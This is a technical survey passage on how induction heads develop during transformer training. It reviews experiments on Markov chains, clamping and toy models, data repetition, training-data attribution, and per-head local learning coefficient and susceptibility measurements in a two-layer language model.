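It is hard to list every strategy a language model might use on real text, so in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. The chains used two or three different tokens. Every training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence and couldn't store them in its weights.

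Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A. Three strategies give different predictions for the next token:

| Strategy | Evidence used | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.50 |
| In-context unigrams | B is 3 of the 8 tokens so far | About 0.38 |
| In-context bigrams | B followed 3 of the 4 earlier A's | 0.67 |

The last figure is $(3+1)/(4+2)$. The extra counts are there because, before seeing any data, all transition probabilities are equally likely.

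The transformers went through these strategies in order. The loss fell quickly, stayed near the level of the unigram strategy for a long time, and then fell quickly again as the model switched to bigrams. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it combines all earlier matches to estimate a probability. In a one-layer model, the second drop in loss never happened. When each token depended on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages, ending with in-context 3-grams.

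The word "bigram" means different things for the language model and for models trained on Markov chains. The language model learns bigram frequencies in LM1 and stores them in its weights. With the bigram strategy on Markov chains, a model instead gets the frequencies from the context, so this strategy corresponds to the induction heads of LM4. In both cases, the model learns a simpler way of predicting first.

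Hoogland and colleagues' linear regression model also learned a context-free answer first. It predicted zero, which is the best guess without context because the rules it had to infer average out to zero. In related models trained on a limited set of rules, the average was not exactly zero, and early predictions were closer to the average rule's predictions than to zero. This suggests that the models were learning the best context-free answer and not just producing small outputs.

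Edelman and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about inferring the order in which the two layers learn from their attention patterns. The second layer's attention depends on what the first layer writes, so its pattern could look wrong even when its weights were nearly finished, if the first layer wasn't yet supplying the right information. In a simplified version of their model, the second layer started to learn first, although the evidence from full transformers was less clear. In the language model, previous-token scores rise before prefix-matching scores, but this doesn't prove that the first layer's *weights* were ready first.

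Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the order also depends on the data. They drew all the training sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains. Their transformers, which included MLP layers, started with the unigram strategy whatever the size of the set. With more than about 94 chains, the models then switched abruptly to a statistical induction head. With fewer, they instead memorised the chains and learned to recognise which one a sequence came from.

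Gibson and colleagues also examined what happens while the loss is flat. They reduced the transformer to a much simpler model, in which two numbers dominate the change. One, $\delta$, is how strongly the first layer prefers the previous token. The other, $\beta$, is how strongly the second layer matches the current token against what the first layer has stored. Near the unigram solution, the loss is approximately

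$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-c_\beta\,\beta-c_\delta\,\delta,$$

where $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$ are small positive constants. Training therefore slowly increases both numbers, with $\beta$ growing faster. The loss barely changes until they are large enough for the softmax to concentrate attention on the right tokens, and then it drops sharply.

$\delta$ grows because, averaged over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely to match the token just before the current one. Attending to the previous token therefore helps the first layer predict the next token directly, though the finished induction head doesn't use that prediction. When Gibson and colleagues removed this advantage by resampling the second-to-last token, $\delta$ grew much more slowly at first, because its growth then depended on $\beta$.

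Something similar could explain the early connections in the language model. The previous token directly helps complete n-grams, so first-layer heads can reduce the loss by attending to it before any induction head can use the result. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the previous-token heads started out predicting n-grams. But the language model's loss fell throughout LM2 instead of plateauing, and nobody seems to have measured whether the same small biases drive the growth of K-composition there.

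## Which of these steps does an induction head require?

The two-layer language model learns bigram statistics first, then common n-grams, and then forms induction heads. This order doesn't show that induction heads depend on the earlier steps, since bigram statistics may come first just because they are easier to learn.

Researchers must interfere with a step to find out whether it is necessary. Removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model relies on that head at that checkpoint, as Barez and colleagues point out. Stronger evidence comes from changing the architecture, the activations or the data during training and checking whether induction heads still form and how long they take.

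A step can also be necessary for the finished circuit without having to come first. For example, an induction head needs some record of the previous token to work, but the rest of the circuit might start to form while that record is still poor.

### Building the previous token into the keys

With the blended keys mentioned earlier, Olsson and colleagues intervened on the architecture. They gave each head $h$ an extra trainable number $\alpha^h$ and replaced its key at position $j$ with

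$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\sigma$ converts $\alpha^h$ into a number between 0 and 1. They call the result a smeared key. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1, the head is ordinary. If it is 0, each position has the key of the token before it. In the "Dursley" example, the key at the first "urs" would then represent "D", and the head at the second "D" could find that position without help from an earlier layer.

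Smeared keys let one-layer models go through the phase change. In models with two or more layers, in-context learning improved earlier than usual.

The deeper models could have built previous-token heads, but they improved sooner when they didn't have to. Learning to supply information about the previous token must therefore account for part of the usual delay.

It's hard to know how large a part this plays, because smeared keys give every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens. That should also help with n-grams, so all of the learning may have happened earlier. Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where smearing the keys made less difference.

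### Fixing activations during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh and colleagues, separates the parts of the circuit more finely. Its small transformer has two attention-only layers and learns from short sequences of handwritten characters and labels. For example, in the sequence A 0 B 1 A, character A has label 0 and B has label 1, so the model has to answer 0 after the second A. Each sequence pairs characters with labels at random, so the model can't store the answers in its weights.

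The loss on this task stays for a long time at about 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context, then drops almost to zero when induction heads form. To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues held some activations at their ideal values from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and let the network learn everything else. They kept only one second-layer head active, since one is enough for the task.

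The circuit can be divided into three steps. In the first, the first layer records at each position which token came before it. In the matching step, the induction head compares the current token with those records. In the copying step, it sends the label it finds to the output.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
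| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |

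Supplying correct attention to the previous token barely helped by itself. Supplying the whole first-layer step helped more, but some of that gain may have come from the method, which kept the record of the previous token completely separate from the current token. The plateau went away only when two of the three steps were supplied. The clearest case was fixing the induction head's attention on the right label, after which the model learned to copy along a smooth curve.

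So no single step is holding up the rest. The delay comes from having to learn several steps that are of little use without one another. A simplified version of their toy model shows how this works. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three steps, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then increases $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three strengths start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. The initial rate is about 0.1 if $c$ is fixed at 1, and 0.9 if both $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1. In the last case, $a$ approaches its final value exponentially, without a plateau.

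This makes curves from ordinary training hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run, gave each one the ideal attention pattern, and measured how well it could copy. Copying seemed to appear suddenly, although it develops smoothly when the model has nothing else to learn. A sudden rise in the score for one part of the circuit can therefore come from that part's dependence on the others.

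It also matters where in the residual stream the first layer writes its record of the previous token. In another experiment, they froze the first layer at its finished weights and trained only the second. Learning was much faster if the finished weights came from a run with the same random initialisation. First layers from other runs also passed on the previous token, but the second layer had to learn to read it from different directions. This suggests that the early rise in K-composition in the language model could be useful, since heads that already read from the right directions would have less to learn. Nobody seems to have tested this by blocking the early rise.

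No particular second-layer head is necessary. Each of the eight could learn the task when it was the only one active, though more slowly than all eight together.

Which step takes longest to learn depends on the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way. The two-layer language model has a small vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain why its induction heads formed about six times later than the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts.

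### A task where the order can be proved

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem enough to prove the order in which the parts form. Their model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different signals never overlap.

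For vectors of length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can only reach a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, whatever the size of the model or the task. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step follows the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the item and label vectors, or the position vectors, leaves the data distribution unchanged.

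If a rotation leaves the data unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. The only square matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so training can only scale each block of weights up or down as a whole. Blocks that act on positions can also change by a multiple of one fixed matrix, which links each item's position to its label's. This leaves 3 free parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

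Training the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent produced final weights with the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers became large. Together, these three form an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the repeated item attend to the label with a matching record, and the third sends that label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues then held the other 16 numbers at zero throughout training. The loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. So in this model, the induction head can form without the weights learning any other strategy.

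They also worked out how long each of the three numbers takes to reach 1/2. This part needs further assumptions, including that only these three can change and that the question is always about the last pair. Writing $T_{\text{copy}}$, $T_{\text{match}}$ and $T_{\text{prev}}$ for the three times,

$$T_{\text{copy}}<T_{\text{match}}<T_{\text{prev}},$$

where $T_{\text{copy}}$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the other two in proportion to $N^2$. For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the wait for an induction head.

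Copying is learned first because it is useful even with untrained attention. An untrained head attends equally to everything, so it returns an average of all the items and labels. The right label has a weight of about $1/N$ in that average, so outputting the average is slightly better than outputting nothing. Once copying works, attending to the right label helps. But the first layer is still averaging too, so its record of the matching item is also weak, and the two weak signals multiply to give a gradient of about $1/N^2$. Attention to the previous item is learned last, and quickly, because everything that depends on it is already in place.

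The order is reversed in the language model, where the scores show attention to the previous token rising before prefix matching. This is probably because the tasks differ. Muşat and colleagues train only on the final answer, so attending to the previous item doesn't help until the second layer can use it. In ordinary text, the previous token also helps to complete n-grams. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment on Markov chains, previous-token attention grew more slowly at first when they removed its direct benefit, which supports this explanation.

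A previous-token head is therefore necessary for the usual circuit but doesn't have to be ready first. The result also suggests that an early, rough solution can be a step toward the final one. In this model, the finished induction head uses the same output weight that first produced a crude average.

### Attention on other tasks

Attention can be the bottleneck on tasks that don't involve induction. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, mostly studied a one-layer transformer that computes moving sums. Given 3, 5, 9, it should output 3, 8, 14, where each number after the first is the sum modulo 17 of two neighbouring inputs.

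Here too the loss stays flat for a while and then drops sharply. During the plateau the model gets the first output right, since that only requires copying, but tends to repeat itself on the rest. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions on several other tasks. When adding multi-digit numbers, for instance, the model predicts the final carry before it can do the rest of the sum.

The share of attention that went to the relevant inputs rose gradually towards 0.8, with a clear increase while the loss was still flat. Directly multiplying the attention weight on those inputs by 10 shortened the loss plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

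In the most informative experiment, researchers froze parts of a trained model and retrained the rest from scratch. When they froze the attention weights and embeddings, there was no significant plateau. The plateau remained when they froze either the MLP layer or the embeddings and output layer together.

This agrees with the clamping experiments, in which fixing the induction head's attention also removed the plateau. It is also weak evidence that learning bigrams first does little to speed up later learning, because a language model stores much of its bigram knowledge in its embedding and unembedding, and the finished versions of those parts helped little here. But moving sums have no bigram statistics worth storing, so we can't conclude from this what happens in text.

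### How much repetition does the data need?

An induction head lowers the loss only if pairs of tokens recur. To find out how often they have to recur, Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

According to the formula, induction heads start to form after about 23% fewer training steps if the batch size is doubled, and about 35% fewer if the context length is doubled. In both cases, the model trains on more tokens in total before they start to form.

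Muşat and colleagues prove that longer contexts slow learning in a task where the model makes one prediction per sequence, so a longer context adds only distractors. In ordinary text, a longer context also adds predictions and repeated pairs, so the effect of context length there only seems to contradict the proof. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another synthetic task in the same way.

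A lack of repetition is probably also the main reason induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, since such short contexts contain few repeats. Aoyama and colleagues kept the context length fixed and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated bigram. Induction heads didn't form when only 30% of passages had one.

In a further experiment they generated text from the bigram statistics of web text, with a context of 64 tokens, and controlled two properties of the repeats. The *frequency* $f$ is how often the model meets a token A that has already appeared in the context with some B after it. The *reliability* $r$ is how often B then follows again. After training 60 models, they fitted a boundary between the settings that produced induction heads and those that didn't:

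$$r\approx0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

When 10% of tokens offer a chance to use induction, the repeated pair has to be right about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. That rises to about 89% when only 1% of tokens offer a chance. This reliability matters more than twice as much as the frequency of those chances. When the pair was right only 10% of the time, induction heads didn't form at any frequency, even 90%.

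This is good evidence that repetition is necessary, because the experiments changed the data while keeping the architecture the same. The exact boundary is less certain outside this setting. Other properties of the data also mattered near the boundary. In fully synthetic data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members behaved alike.

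### Changing what the model learns from

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the most direct test on the two-layer language model itself. They used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely associated with the induction circuit, multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and retrained the model four times for each setting.

Almost no induction heads formed with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores than with normal weights. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

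With a weight of 0, the model still reads repeated phrases but gets no benefit from predicting them. So repetition in the context is not enough, and training also has to reward the model for using it. Şahin and colleagues got the same result in a model with 1 billion parameters when they left repeated pairs out of the loss.

The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, which complicates their role as a precursor. Their later growth seems to depend partly on the induction heads that read from them. If they developed only because they help with n-grams, removing the reward for induction should have made little difference to them. That dependence would fit the original run, in which previous-token scores kept rising while the induction heads formed.

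That conclusion is tentative, partly because the intervention wasn't very precise. The measure Wang and Murfet used to choose tokens contrasts induction patterns with word endings, and the reweighting also changed how heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. They also stopped training at around step 20,000, only 3,000 steps after the induction heads were largely in place in the original run, so the intervention may have greatly delayed the heads rather than prevented them.

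While Wang and Murfet reweighted single tokens, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training texts that help an induction head to form. They used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and gave each text $z$ an influence score,

$$I(z)=-\nabla_h\ell(z)^{\top}H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h f.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the text, $f$ measures how well the head performs induction, $\nabla_h$ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, and $H_h$ describes the curvature of the loss in those weights. The score is high if training on the text would change the head's weights in a way that improves induction.

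The texts with the highest scores were very repetitive. Many were XML, LaTeX or code, and some were close to nonsense, such as the same four letters over and over. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models, ignoring the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) made induction heads form later, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random texts had little effect. Artificial texts that imitated the repetitive patterns raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% by the end of the period.

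The influential texts affect how fast induction heads form. Chen and colleagues call these texts necessary, which is too strong, because the models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the intervention. Other texts contain enough repetition for the heads to form, though more slowly. Ignoring 95% of the texts during part of the transition did not stop the scores from rising.

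The influential texts also appeared at an even rate throughout the period, without clustering at the transition. When Chen and colleagues replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later steps, all the replacements worked better than random texts. This rules out a sudden run of unusual data as the trigger. Pythia's training texts come in a random order, so useful ones should arrive steadily.

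Even when useful texts are evenly supplied, a text's effect can depend on when the model reads it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) gives an example from a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse on "sparrow".

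They found a similar reversal for induction in language models. Giving more weight to induction tokens early in training delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads, while doing so later sped it up. One explanation is that the model has to learn something else first. Another is that, before the model can use induction, the extra weight pushes it towards worse ways of predicting these tokens, such as memorising particular phrases.

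In Wang and Murfet's experiment, extra weight from the start of training made induction heads form sooner. The two results are compatible if the later benefit outweighs the early harm, but they make it hard to argue that a model must first spend a fixed period on simpler patterns.

### Which precursors are necessary?

| Precursor | Best evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token information | Smeared keys, clamping | Necessary for the usual circuit, but doesn't have to come first |
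| Token matching | Clamping | Necessary |
| Copying | Clamping | Necessary |
| Repeated patterns | Changes to the data and the loss | Necessary, and the loss has to reward their use |
| Bigram knowledge | Order of learning | Comes first in language models, but not necessary in general |
| N-gram knowledge | Order of learning | Comes first, and may help previous-token heads to form |

Matching and copying are necessary by definition, so the experiments on them mainly help explain the delay. Previous-token information is necessary only for the usual circuit, not for the position-based one that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2.

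Induction heads can't depend on bigram statistics stored in the weights, because they formed in three tasks that have no stable bigrams to learn. Singh and colleagues paired characters and labels at random in every sequence, Muşat and colleagues used random vectors, and Edelman and colleagues drew a new Markov chain for each sequence.

However, no head learned to match prefixes when Aoyama and colleagues generated each token independently of the one before and then added repeated pairs, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. They conclude that some dependence between neighbouring tokens appears to be necessary in their setup, but warn that some of these models showed partial induction on other measures. Such dependence can't be a general requirement, given the three tasks above. Bigram structure may make models more likely to use earlier tokens at all when the vocabulary is large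 (10,000 tokens in this experiment).

Bigram and n-gram knowledge aren't sufficient either, since one-layer models learn both and never form ordinary induction heads. Ordinary text also wasn't enough for the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying.

It is not yet known whether n-grams speed up the formation of induction heads in real text. They may help previous-token heads start to form, but nobody seems to have trained a language model on text with the n-grams removed and the repeats left in place. One way to do this would be to apply a different random permutation of the vocabulary to each text. Phrases repeated within a text would still repeat, but n-grams would no longer be consistent across texts. If previous-token heads and induction heads both formed later as a result, that would suggest n-grams help them form and aren't just easier to learn first.

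## What do measurements of single heads show?

The estimated LLC of the whole model rises by 8.62 in LM4, but the estimator perturbs all the weights at once, so the rise could come from the induction heads, other heads or the embedding. The whole-model estimate might also hardly change if one head became more degenerate while another became less so.

Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC for one head at a time. They call these estimates, and the ones on other datasets described earlier, refined LLCs.

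### Restricting the LLC to one head

Let $v^*$ be the weights of one head at a checkpoint, and let $u^*$ be all the other weights. Keep $u^*$ fixed, and let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings $v$ near $v^*$ for which

$$|\ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)|<\epsilon,$$

where $\ell'$ is the average loss on some chosen source of text. The refined LLC is

$$-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

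This is the ordinary definition in another form, since halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$. A *weight-refined* LLC varies only some of the weights and still measures the loss on the training data. A *data-refined* LLC varies all the weights but measures the loss on other text, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two, for example by varying one head's weights and measuring the loss on code.

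To estimate a weight-refined LLC, the sampler takes the usual SGLD steps but changes only the chosen head's weights, which number about 33,000, or 1% of the model. For a data-refined LLC, both the gradients and the average loss are computed on the new text.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole. If the loss is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, the LLC is 1/2, but each weight also has a refined LLC of 1/2, because fixing one weight stops it from cancelling changes in the other. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, the LLC at the origin is again 1/2, but each weight has a refined LLC of 0, because the loss stays at zero while the other weight is fixed at zero. Refined LLCs are therefore useful for comparing heads and for following one head over time, but not for dividing the rise of 8.62 among the heads.

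Switching datasets also worsens the problem of checkpoints that aren't minima, because there is little reason to expect a model trained on the filtered Pile to be at a minimum of the loss on code, even at the end of training. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their values are accurate, but they expect them to rank two heads in the right order.

### Heads that do similar things have similar curves

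Wang and colleagues checked the refined LLCs against a classification of the heads by what they do at the end of training. For each head, they took the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most when that head was ablated and matched them against templates for repeated sequences, brackets and common phrases.

| Heads | Type | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Attend to the token before |
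| 0:5 | Current-token | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Multigram | Help predict common sequences; 0:7 also helps match brackets |
| 1:0 to 1:5 | Multigram | Help predict common sequences; 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks, and 1:3 completes pairs such as "neither ... nor" |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Continue repeated sequences |

They then gave clustering algorithms the refined LLC curves of each head on the Pile and on code, without the labels. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated 1:6 and 1:7 from the other six heads. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so this is unlikely to be chance. With more clusters, the bracket-matching heads 1:3 and 1:5 were also grouped as a pair.

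The first-layer heads clustered less cleanly. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads, and which heads separated next depended on the algorithm. The grouping of 0:0 may not be a mistake, because this head developed unusually. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head.

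Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, since the standard quality scores didn't work well with only eight curves per layer. That leaves some room for picking the number that looks best. But when the clusters from the original run were used to sort the heads in three other runs, most heads were sorted correctly, with a few errors in the first layer.

The clustering depends on the shape of the whole curve, and Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. It therefore identifies an induction head only after the head has formed. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of LLC research in general, saying that researchers match transitions to known events after training and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

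In the second layer, the induction and bracket-matching heads ended with lower weight-refined LLCs than the heads that had memorised many different sequences. Among the multigram heads, those that had memorised more sequences had higher values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC in bits, because one rule covers every case of induction, while memorising phrases takes separate information for each one.

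The count of sequences is rough, though. It comes from only the 1,000 most affected tokens, so it measures how varied those tokens are rather than how much a head stores. The comparison also covers only a few heads.

### Code separates the two induction heads

Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads had higher refined LLCs on code than on the Pile, and that multigram heads specialising in ordinary phrases had lower ones. They had expected both results because code is so repetitive.

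The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, ended training with almost the same value on the Pile, but on code the value for 1:6 was much higher. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code.

Ablating the heads supported this. The tokens whose predictions worsened most without head 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those whose predictions worsened most without head 1:7. The prefix-matching score couldn't have revealed this difference because it uses random tokens and so treats all repeated pairs alike.

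### Two induction heads, two formation times

The evidence that head 1:7 formed before head 1:6 comes from their refined LLC curves on code. Each curve rises to a peak as the head forms, and both the inflection point and the peak come several thousand steps earlier for 1:7.

Wang and colleagues checked this with the ICL score, which involves no sampling. At each checkpoint they replaced the output of one induction head with its average, so that any remaining induction came from the other. The ICL score dropped around the time of the peak for 1:7 when they replaced the output of 1:6, and later, around the time of the peak for 1:6, when they replaced that of 1:7. When they let the weights of both heads vary together, the peak came as the ordinary ICL score stopped falling.

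This is good evidence because two very different measurements agree. Disabling a head can distort the ICL score, but the distortion should mostly shift the score's level and is unlikely to produce the right delay for both heads by coincidence.

LM4 lasts only 8,500 steps, so the delay takes up a large part of it. The stage is therefore better described as a period in which induction heads form than as a single transition.

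The delay may help explain why 1:6 specialised in code. By the time it formed, 1:7 could already predict many ordinary repeats, which perhaps left more to gain from learning the patterns in code. Retraining the model with 1:7 disabled would be one way to test this guess. The delay can't be a general feature of LM4, because two of Wang and colleagues' four runs produced only one induction head.

### First-layer heads give up simple sequences

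The LLC of the whole model dips in LM3, just before induction heads form. Measurements of single heads also suggest that this happens because first-layer multigram heads stop storing some simple sequences around that time.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the predictions of their one-layer model as the target instead of the true next token. The loss became the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\text{context})\,\|\,f_w(\text{context})\big),$$

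where $M$ is the one-layer model, $f_w$ is the two-layer model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. A one-layer model knows simple multigrams but has no induction heads. A refined LLC computed with this loss should therefore indicate how much of a head's precision goes into simple multigrams.

Early in training, these curves looked like the ordinary ones. They began to diverge around LM3, when the new curves for the first-layer multigram heads started to fall and those for the second-layer heads started to rise. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the first-layer heads were shifting from handling simple sequences to supporting the second layer.

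They found several other signs of this change. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 helped predict "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago". K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers, which had fallen in LM2, began to rise again in LM4.

The most direct test used sentences with brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. This started to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they expected, but it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested by the end of training. So head 1:5 had come to rely on the first-layer heads for nested brackets, which are harder.

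These measurements are convincing evidence that the heads reorganise, but much weaker evidence that the reorganisation causes the dip. The dip ended at step 8,500, while head 0:0 was still predicting "years ago" and before K-composition began to rise. Only the refined LLC curves place the start of the change in LM3.

The estimates in those curves could also fall without the heads having forgotten anything. As the two-layer model improves on the one-layer model, it moves away from the minimum of the new loss, and the resulting slope at the checkpoint lowers the estimate. But this wouldn't easily explain why the estimates fell for first-layer heads and rose for second-layer heads.

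The other training runs offer some support. In all four, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, even in the runs where the whole-model LLC had no dip. Plausibly, multigram heads always become simpler at this point, but the whole-model LLC falls only if their decrease outweighs the increases elsewhere. This would explain why the dip is small and doesn't always appear. *Embryology of a Language Model* and the other studies of this model don't test the idea, since none prevents the reorganisation and checks whether the dip disappears.

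*Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the LLC of a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task fell as the model found more structured solutions, including ones with specialised heads.

### From datasets to single tokens

A refined LLC gives one number for a head on a whole dataset. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed susceptibilities, which can give one number for a head on a single token.

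The calculation starts with a small change to the data. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the training data comes from a new source. The loss becomes $\ell+h\,\Delta\ell$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Local sampling chooses weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta\ell}$ (times the localization term), so the average of any quantity $\phi$ changes at the rate

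$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big|_{h=0}=-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta\ell).$$

Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility, $\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta\ell)$. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to new data from samples drawn with the original data, without retraining the model.

For an attention head, $\phi$ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary. The weight-refined LLC is based on the average of $\phi$. Up to constant factors, a susceptibility is roughly how fast a head's weight-refined LLC changes as the data changes. For a single token, $\Delta\ell$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss.

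For example, suppose sampling gives only two settings of a head's weights, equally likely. One leaves every loss unchanged. The other raises the overall loss by 0.2 nats and the loss on "urs" in "Dursley" by 1 nat, which is 0.8 nats more than the overall increase. The covariance between the overall loss and this excess is 0.04, so the susceptibility is −0.04. Damaging the head raises the loss on "urs" more than average, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". They interpret a positive susceptibility as "suppression", meaning that the head makes the token harder to predict.

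### The second component picks out the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets at the end of training. They put the results for each layer in a table, with a row for every token and a column for every head, and applied principal component analysis.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Heads |
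|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly matches the bracket-matching heads |

The second component separates the known previous-token and induction heads, along with the current-token head, from all the others. In the data, it separates repeated pairs of tokens from word endings. The heads in the induction circuit tend to express repeated pairs, while the others tend to suppress them.

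Because the first component weights all heads alike, the second had to split the heads in some way, but not necessarily with these particular heads together. The same grouping by role appeared in all four training runs, even though different heads play these roles in different runs. This consistency makes the result convincing even though the component explains little of the variance.

It is less clear that the current-token head, 0:5, belongs in the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues' circuit contains only previous-token and induction heads. In Wang and colleagues' K-composition scores, 0:5 stands out for its links to the second-layer *multigram* heads. These scores rise sharply towards the end of LM4 and fall early in LM5. *Embryology of a Language Model* includes 0:5 in the circuit by definition. The second component therefore picks out the known circuit plus one head whose role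 nobody fully understands.

The very large first component may come partly from how Baker and colleagues calculate the covariance. A covariance subtracts the product of two averages. They take the average of $\phi$ from samples in which one head varies, but the average of $\Delta\ell$ from samples in which all the weights vary. Every head's susceptibility for a token therefore includes a term for how much the loss on that token rises when all the weights vary. This term is the same for every head, apart from a scale factor that their analysis removes.

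A term shared by all heads would make easily predicted tokens look suppressed by every head, because damage to the whole model worsens the prediction of those tokens most. The last part of "wavelength" is easy to predict, and it has one of the highest positive susceptibilities in several heads. Calculating the shared term separately would show how much it matters. Until then, the sign of a single susceptibility is an uncertain guide to what a head does, and differences between heads are more reliable.

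Baker and colleagues ran a second analysis on susceptibilities for whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. It again distinguished induction heads from second-layer multigram heads, but it spread the induction circuit over two components and put head 0:5 on the opposite side from heads 1:6 and 1:7. This is stronger evidence for the distinction between head types than for exactly which heads belong to the circuit.

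### Following susceptibilities through the stages

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks the same kind of table over training. It combines both layers, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, and uses UMAP to draw maps that place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The maps show training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

At step 9,000, repeated pairs were still mixed with other tokens in the direction that later separated them, but by step 17,500 they had clearly moved apart. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The attention scores also show induction heads forming in this period. However, the two checkpoints lie on either side of LM4, so comparing them can't show that 1:7 formed before 1:6.

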